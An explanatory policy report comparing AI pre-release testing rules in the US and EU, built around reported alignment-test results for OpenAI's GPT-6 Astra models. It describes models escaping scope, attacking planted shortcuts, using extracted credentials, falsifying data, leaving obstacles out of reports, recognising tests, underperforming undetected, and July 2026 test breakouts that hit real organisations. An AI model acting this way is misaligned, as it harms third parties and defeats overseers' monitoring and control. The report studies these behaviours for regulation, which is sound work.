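# Requirements to test AI models before release: why they differ by jurisdiction and sector, and what common rules would take

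## What a requirement to test before release has to specify

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer releases it to users or, under some rules, before the developer's own staff start using it in their work. Developers run most of these tests themselves. Since 2023, governments have begun to set conditions on the tests, and these vary widely. California requires large developers to publish how they assess severe risks. Illinois will add a yearly independent audit from 2028. The US federal government invites developers to share models early but does not require it.

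*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found that they converge on a few measures: a safety framework (the developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks), publication of that framework, a risk assessment for the model, and steps to reduce any risks found. They differ on whether anyone outside the company has to test the model. Such details matter because a duty to "test before release" can mean almost anything unless the rule specifies them.

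### Models, compute and deployment

Most of these rules concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable. That definition is hard to apply in law because nobody knows how capable a model is until someone has tested it. Legislators therefore tend to use training compute as a proxy, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25, a tenth of that.

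A FLOP count measures the amount of computation, not its speed, but the same letters often stand for operations per second, and even specialist papers on these laws confuse the two. President Joe Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), distinguished them by setting a threshold of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations *per second* for a computing cluster. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

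A testing requirement also has to define "release." External deployment means making a model available to third parties, which triggers California's public report, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Internal deployment means use by the developer itself, for instance to write code or run experiments. A model with access to the developer's systems can do damage there weeks before any customer sees it, and a rule tied to external release does not cover that period. California separately requires large developers to send the state's emergency-services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). These summaries stay confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis.

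### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it. For example, testers might give it a program with a known security flaw, the tools a human security researcher would use, and many attempts, then record whether it produces a working attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such assessments as checks for capabilities specified in advance. It stresses proper elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Without proper elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, since the testers may have used a bad prompt or withheld a tool that a real attacker would have.

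A safeguard test checks whether a model's refusals and filters hold against misuse, not whether the model has the ability to cause harm. The testers take the finished product, pose as ordinary users, and try to get the same attack from it by rephrasing the request, wrapping it in a story, or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody asks for anything harmful. For example, testers might tell a model to repair a program and authorise it to access only one folder, but set up the task so that the quickest repair needs a password stored in another folder. They then count how often the model takes the password and how often it leaves this out of its report to the user.

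The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A model that writes working attacks shows a dangerous capability, but the product built on it may refuse every such request and pass the safeguard test. (Executive Order 14110 still counted such a model as dangerous, because its definition applied even if users received the model with safeguards.) Filters on users' requests do little about the password in the other folder, because no user asked for it. A weak model may constantly overstep its instructions but lack the skill to do much harm.

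Alignment results are also the hardest to interpret. One working attack proves that a model has a capability, but a tendency has to be measured as a rate, and a small sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model oversteps its limits once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, even though it would occur about 1,000 times in a million tasks after release. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, which may not hold if it recognises that it is being tested.

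Laws can name the harm without requiring this kind of measurement. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). Executive Order 14110 also listed evasion of human control through deception, but as something a model might be *able* to do, so a developer could respond with a capability evaluation and never test how the model behaves unprompted. Testers can cover both. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers offensive hacking and biological risks as well as strategic deception.

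### Legal forms, from disclosure to preclearance

The least demanding legal form is published disclosure. The developer must tell the public what it did, and readers can draw their own conclusions. California requires developers to publish a report before or at deployment that states whether outside evaluators took part, and a developer may lawfully report that none did.

Voluntary access for government goes further in one respect, because officials can examine the model themselves, but only if the developer agrees. The current American version dates from *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria cover few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

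A compliance audit is compulsory and independent, but it examines the company rather than its models. The Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor does not have to test any model, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak safety framework could still get a good result. CSIS classifies the Illinois duty as third-party evaluation, which seems too generous given the statute's phrase "independent audit of compliance", as quoted by DLA Piper (2026).

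In a third-party evaluation proper, someone independent of the developer tests the model itself. On its own, this produces a finding and leaves the release decision with the company. Where the law requires a conformity assessment, the maker must show that the product meets set requirements before selling it, sometimes through its own checks and sometimes through an outside body. The requirements must therefore be precise enough to check against. Preclearance is the strongest form because an authority must approve the product before it can be sold, as with new medicines. If the authority does not respond, the product stays off the market, whereas under every lighter form it could go on sale.

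This ranking by force is rough, and it does not reflect how much anyone learns about the model. A government laboratory with two months and a willing developer may learn far more than a statutory auditor who reads meeting minutes.

### Seven questions for any mandate

Whatever its legal form, a requirement to test has to answer seven questions:

1. Which models does it cover?
2. Who tests them?
3. What access do the testers get?
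4. What do they measure?
5. What result counts as failure?
6. What follows from failure?
7. When must the test happen again?

Suppose a rule said only, "Every developer shall test its frontier models for danger before release." This invented rule leaves all of these questions open, and a developer might want to do as little as possible to comply with it.

A developer could first deny that its model is a frontier model. A compute threshold makes this harder, but a capable model can still fall below it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI announced in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Developers and regulators could also disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate artificial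 training data, or the compute used in a training run that crashed and restarted. Two states with the same threshold could therefore reach different answers about the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law cover companies, for example based on their annual spending on AI research and development. That would remove much of the counting problem, but the other six questions would remain.

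Even if a rule covers the model, the developer can have its own staff test it a week before launch unless the rule specifies who must do the testing and when. If the rule requires outside testers but doesn't specify their access, the developer can give them an afternoon with the public chat window, where they can't tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. Measuring capability usually requires a version with the safeguards off, and evaluating alignment requires records of what the model did at each step, since its final answer may omit relevant behavior. Developers have reasons to resist deep access. The Congressional Research Service observes that companies in the federal scheme may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.

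The invented rule doesn't specify how to measure "danger", so the developer can choose a test on which its model scores too low to seem dangerous. Even an alarming result changes nothing if no one has set a limit beforehand. For this reason, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be prepared to pause if those protections are missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares company policies that include conditions for halting development and deployment. The invented rule has no such conditions, so the developer can run the test, find that the model is dangerous, file the result and still release it on schedule.

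A requirement also has to specify how long a test result remains valid. If a developer tests a model in March, trains it further in April, and in May lets it use more computation on each answer, the March result no longer describes the current product. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that using more computation per answer improves performance on many tasks without new training. California's rule is triggered by a new or "substantially modified" model, which would cover the April training if it counts as substantial. It is less clear that the rule covers the May change.

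A fully specified rule might require developers to give a government institute every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP sixty days before external deployment, with its safeguards off. The institute would test the model on 50 hacking tasks and 500 tasks that offer a forbidden shortcut. If the model succeeded in more than five attacks or took more than five shortcuts, its release would be blocked until it stayed within both limits on a new test. Any further training or increase in computation per answer would also require a new test. These figures are all arbitrary, but they are specific enough to criticize. If failing the test did not block release, the rule would produce only an expensive report.

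### From Executive Order 14110 to the Seoul commitments

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful models, under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reports were to cover training plans, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until officials settled the technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

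The order required companies to report test results. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, this meant the results of *any* tests they had run on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that had run none had no results to report. These reporting provisions also didn't let officials hold back a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, which Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* summarises. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of rescissions.

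Two days after Biden signed, the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, joined the EU in declaring that developers of unusually powerful AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, including through testing. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names both deliberate misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, then met the leading companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their view that governments should ensure that external evaluations take place before and after deployment. It says these evaluations should address potentially harmful capabilities, but its description of them does not mention alignment.

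Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which was to test the next generation of models but relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises of the period. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that others joined later. The companies undertook to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme,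 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This last commitment sets a strict consequence for failure, but each company set its own thresholds, involved governments and outside evaluators "as appropriate", and faced no legal penalty for breaking its commitments. To supply part of what was missing, 27 nations agreed at the close of the summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced.

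## What alignment tests found before two OpenAI releases

In autumn 2026 OpenAI made two release decisions of the kind that the Seoul commitments had left to companies. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by the end of that month it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October. Alignment tests were a factor in both decisions. No authority had to approve either one. The US federal review of Astra was voluntary, and the UK institute that tested it has no legal power to block a model's release.

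### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's safety framework, a model at the critical level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. It then concluded that Astra did meet the critical level, but released it with more safeguards.

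The capability finding delayed the release but did not stop it, and much of the case for going ahead rested on alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures behind that claim are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical document published on launch day. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), launched at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute, also ran alignment tests. The table gives the main results. Its last row comes from a post that AISI published on 28 September, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

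| What the testers counted | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a safety monitor's refusal | OpenAI | 0% | 5% |
| Looking for another way after an access warning | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Attacks on a planted, unauthorised shortcut | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work | OpenAI | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Severe flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
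| Falsified data labels in a research task | Apollo Research | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
| Completed attacks outside the authorised scope | UK AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

For the test in the third row, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and put a second copy of the answer on a server outside the assigned target. A model should leave that server alone even if it keeps failing at the real problem. Sol attacked the server in more than half of the runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3% of the time.

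For the coding tasks, OpenAI replayed past work by its own staff. It left each conversation unchanged, had both models produce the next step with simulated tools, and used another model to grade the result. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages.

Astra did worse than Sol on only one test in the table, AISI's. AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's response, so nothing reached a real system. OpenAI's filters for blocking hacking were off. AISI counted how often each model left the exercise and carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.5,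 an older model, never completed such an attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

The launch-day card reports this behaviour, so OpenAI knew about it when it released Astra. The company says it was confident in the release because it judged that Astra was still more likely than Sol to respect restrictions across its evaluations as a whole. This standard is relative, so it would allow the release of a model with serious failings as long as the previous model had more.

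### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Much less is known about the second decision. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI both ran the tests and judged the results. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, gives a slightly different reason, that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

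Companies normally publish system cards, and the report that California requires, when they release a model, so there may be no public record of test results for a model they hold back. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on the same tests or whether OpenAI had tightened its standard. The difference matters to anyone who wants to write that standard into law.

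OpenAI published the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's summary, in which OpenAI reports that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. thezvi thinks similar scores mean lost ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, but the figures on evaluation awareness below lend it some support.

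### From a failure rate to a pass mark

Suppose a law blocked the release of any model that carried out unrequested attacks in more than 20% of test runs. Astra would fail on the 29.2% that AISI reported, but pass on the system card's figure for AISI's testing, which was 12% (60 of 499 samples). Chance can't explain the gap, because the margin of error around 12% with 499 samples is only about three percentage points. Something about the test must have differed, perhaps the set-up, the version of the model or the definition of an attack. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared. A law would have to specify all of these details for repeated tests to produce consistent results.

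It would also have to specify the instructions. The rate was 12% when they didn't say whether the internet was in scope. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 0.4% (2 of 500), a thirtieth of what it had been. A developer could reasonably argue that a competent customer states the limits of a task, and a regulator could reasonably reply that many customers won't.

The results also depend on the choice of test. OpenAI's planted shortcut and AISI's simulation both give a model a hacking problem it can hardly solve and a way to go out of bounds, yet they rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders. OpenAI developed its test after an incident in July (described below) and says it did not build training environments to target the test. But its training does penalise cheating on other tasks, so Astra may have learned to avoid shortcuts that look like the ones it was penalised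 for. Skill may also explain some of the difference, because a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model could try one and fail. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, as well as completing more attacks, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

OpenAI could also object that AISI tested the model without the standard safeguards, which should block this behaviour in the product it sells. A law about alignment would presumably require testing without safeguards, because that shows how the model itself behaves. If the law were about harm to the public, it might instead require testing the product with its safeguards on.

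Capability scores are no easier to write into law. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours. A legal limit of 24 hours would clear the model only if those runs counted as failures.

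AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. Every model it checked for cheating attempted it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and a cheated solution can look like a real one, so whoever applies the pass mark has to examine the records of each run.

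Test results also depend on time budgets and set-up errors. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, hardened it against intrusion and deliberately left no way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded mostly failures. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI disclosed the error and the result is still informative, but a developer whose release depended on it would have good grounds for appeal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, had concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened",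 in which case a legal text would have to define the term.

### Models that recognise a test

Another problem for alignment tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may have existed only in testing.

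OpenAI reports that Apollo Research read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and found remarks about being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 had made such remarks in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra shows still more signs of awareness that it is being evaluated, according to the summary of its system card.

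Realistic tests make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, but do not remove the problem. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI also showed a judge model the real continuation of a task and Astra's simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that voiced awareness does not explain Astra's advantage on those tasks, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

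A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or worse if it believes its surroundings are fake and nobody can be harmed. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it, so the 29.2% could overstate what it would do on the live internet. AISI doesn't find this reassuring, because in earlier security incidents models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted bounds.

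This complicates a legal pass mark. A developer whose model fails can argue that the model detected that the test was fake, and critics can argue the same about a model that passes.

### What a clean record establishes

Even if a test avoids all these problems and the model never fails it, the regulator still has to work out how often the model might fail in use.

Let p be the chance of failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

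| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. But a regulator who wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a million needs about three million runs without a failure. That may be feasible for short conversations, but it isn't for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median cost per solve on the Zero Energy network was $429, and at that price even 30,000 runs would cost about $13 million.

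The calculation also depends on conditions that alignment tests rarely meet, including that the runs resemble real use. In Apollo's research task, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate was then at most 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than eleven times the bound. The bound applied only to prompts that included the explanation, and a developer cannot count on its users to include it.

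The runs also have to be independent. If 30,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 1,000 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the test is only as informative as 30 runs and the bound is about 10%. Real repeats are partly independent, so a rule that specifies only the number of runs lets a developer comply by repeating a few easy scenarios.

Finally, the testers have to notice failures when they happen. If their monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. This is a practical concern with Astra because OpenAI reports that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and that Astra could underperform undetected when told to. OpenAI found no flags at its highest severity level in the 54,218 coding tasks, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with up to about 55 such cases per million tasks. That figure assumes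 a perfect monitor and tasks like those of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI warns that the results are more informative about internal use than about use by customers.

### Harm during the tests

A test before release is meant to catch a problem before it can hurt anyone. In July 2026 the tests themselves caused harm.

That month, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which was not Astra, had taken part, according to MacRumors (2026). METR's review in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a mistake left a test environment connected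 to the internet. Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

Government testers had the same problem. On 28 July AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs an agent acted without authorisation on the live internet against real people and organisations, as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports. AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI attributes two of them to its model. AISI has described the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in controlled evaluations. That is partly fair, but the controls failed to prevent these actions.

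A law that requires more testing, on harder tasks and with safeguards turned off, will create more situations like this unless it also sets rules for the test environment. At a minimum, those rules would require isolation from the internet, monitoring that can stop a run, and reporting of escapes. On 1 October, AISI published the changes it had made to its own security and the work that remains. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved versions of the model), monitors all of the model's tool use, and requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it as a coding agent. It also accepts that models with Astra's cyber capabilities need safeguards during development as well as before deployment. The first decision that depends on a test therefore comes well before release, but only by the company's choice.

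In September 2026 OpenAI went further and proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. AISI defined a safety case in 2024 as a step-by-step argument that a system is safe in a specific setting, such as a training run or a deployment. Unlike a pass mark, it can combine several kinds of evidence, and it requires the developer to show why the next stage is safe. It also fits the timing of the July incidents, because a check just before release would have missed all of them.

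It is less clear how strong such an argument could be for a model like Astra. The simplest safety case is that the model can't do serious damage, and in November 2024 AISI published a template for making this case about offensive hacking. OpenAI can no longer argue this about Astra's cyber capabilities. It could argue that monitoring would catch misbehaviour, but Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Or it could argue that Astra is aligned, but that would mean giving the test results discussed above more weight than Apollo, for one, was willing to give them.

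Another problem is that evidence about a more capable model comes from testing it, so someone must train it first, and the July incidents happened in such tests. A developer could partly avoid this problem by training in short stages and using each checkpoint to argue that the next stage is safe. This works if abilities grow gradually, but an ability that appears suddenly would invalidate the argument partway through a stage. If the developer both writes and accepts the safety case, the decision stays with the developer, as it did for both Astra models. An outside reviewer would need access to unfinished models, enough staff to judge a long technical argument while an expensive training run waits, and the authority to reject it.

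## The EU: evaluation duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires developers to evaluate general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test models itself and impose fines, but it does not approve models before release, so a developer such as OpenAI would still decide whether to release a model.

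### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models, such as harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can change this threshold as the technology develops.

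Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The two weeks will often start before the model crosses the threshold, because a company that plans a large training run knows roughly how much compute it will use. The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

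The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Its guidance gives criteria such as the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to a model, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Designation partly solves the problem of models like o1-mini, which perform far better than their training compute suggests. But someone has to notice such a model first, and by then it may already be on sale. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

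The rules apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that a company uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that only runs tests on an unreleased model may fall outside this definition, a gap that became important after the incidents of July 2026.

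### The duties in Article 55

All developers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained and tested them, and give the AI Office the results on request, under Article 53. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out in a chart:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
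- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- keep the model adequately secure against cyberattacks.

The full text of the first duty, in *Article 55* (RGPD's online copy of the provision), calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Hardly any standardised protocols exist for alignment. OpenAI's test and AISI's ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders, yet a developer could have used either and claimed to be following the state of the art.

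The second duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, so developers have to account for risks that arise before release. But Article 55 doesn't say when the evaluation must take place, who must carry it out or what result would be unacceptable. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to evaluation before a model first goes on the market and allows internal or independent testing. The Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail.

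### Testing under the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to what the Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test for foreseeable harms.

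Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks that their model might pose. For each risk, they develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

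The Code covers a model's tendencies, or "propensities", as well as its capabilities. Its examples of propensities include acting against human intent, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other AI systems. Evaluations are to measure a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (the tools and access it has) "and/or" effects. Testers also have to reduce the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test. This requirement is directly relevant to models like Astra.

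Signatories assess models at two levels. They run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose themselves. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the computation a model uses on each answer. The last could prompt an evaluation when a model improves without new training. Signatories must also complete a full assessment before placing a model on the market and repeat it later if certain conditions arise, though they need not redo parts that are still valid.

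The Code specifies what a company has to do if a model fails, as the Seoul commitments did, but it lets each company define failure for its own models. The company's safety framework has to define tiers of risk, justify them, and describe the protections needed at each one. It also has to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. If the company finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, it has to add protections and assess the model again.

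### Independent evaluators and the two exceptions

Signatories also have to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. They should get access that includes the model's chain of thought, the numerical activity inside the model as it works, and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

A signatory must use outside evaluators unless its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, similar safety is judged partly by whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

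The first exception makes sense for small updates, since a company shouldn't have to repeat a two-month evaluation for every minor version. But a comparison of benchmark scores can miss a change in behaviour. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored much like GPT-6 Astra overall but reported known obstacles less reliably. The developer initially decides whether such a difference disqualifies a model from being "similarly safe".

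The second exception depends on how many evaluators are available. Few organisations can run serious alignment evaluations of a frontier model, and several developers may want them in the same month. A company that starts looking late could find none available. The Code also doesn't require the company to follow an evaluator's advice, so an evaluator with concerns can't stop a release.

### Signatories and the dispute over the Code's scope

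The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission said in 2026 that most of the relevant providers had signed.

The Act applies equally to companies that stay outside the Code. Under Article 55(2), they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, so in practice the Code is a benchmark for them too.

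Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act's scope. Outside evaluation was controversial throughout the drafting. The Decoder reported that the first draft called for independent testing before deployment and named the AI Office as a possible tester. An industry submission objected that giving evaluators broad access, engineering support and computing budgets went well beyond existing practice, in which companies give selected assessors access on strict terms, sometimes only after release.

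Before the Code existed, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter, had warned against letting companies assess themselves. He gave this warning in August 2024, in the debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

Meta has a reasonable legal argument. Article 55 never mentions outside evaluators, and the preamble allows internal testing. Signing the Code also gives companies limited legal certainty, because under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But Bengio's point is about the quality of the evidence and applies equally to the Code, and the Astra results support him. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's planted-shortcut test, and not AISI's simulation, would have had a much more favorable view of the model. If the Commission thinks outside testing is necessary, the safest legal course would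 be to add that requirement to the Act, so that it also binds Meta.

### Whether EU law requires an alignment test

EU law requires developers to address the risk that alignment tests are meant to detect, but it does not clearly require the tests. The Act's articles never mention alignment. Recital 110 does, but a recital can't create a duty, although it can guide how one is interpreted. The recital's list of risks includes problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase also used in the Bletchley Declaration.

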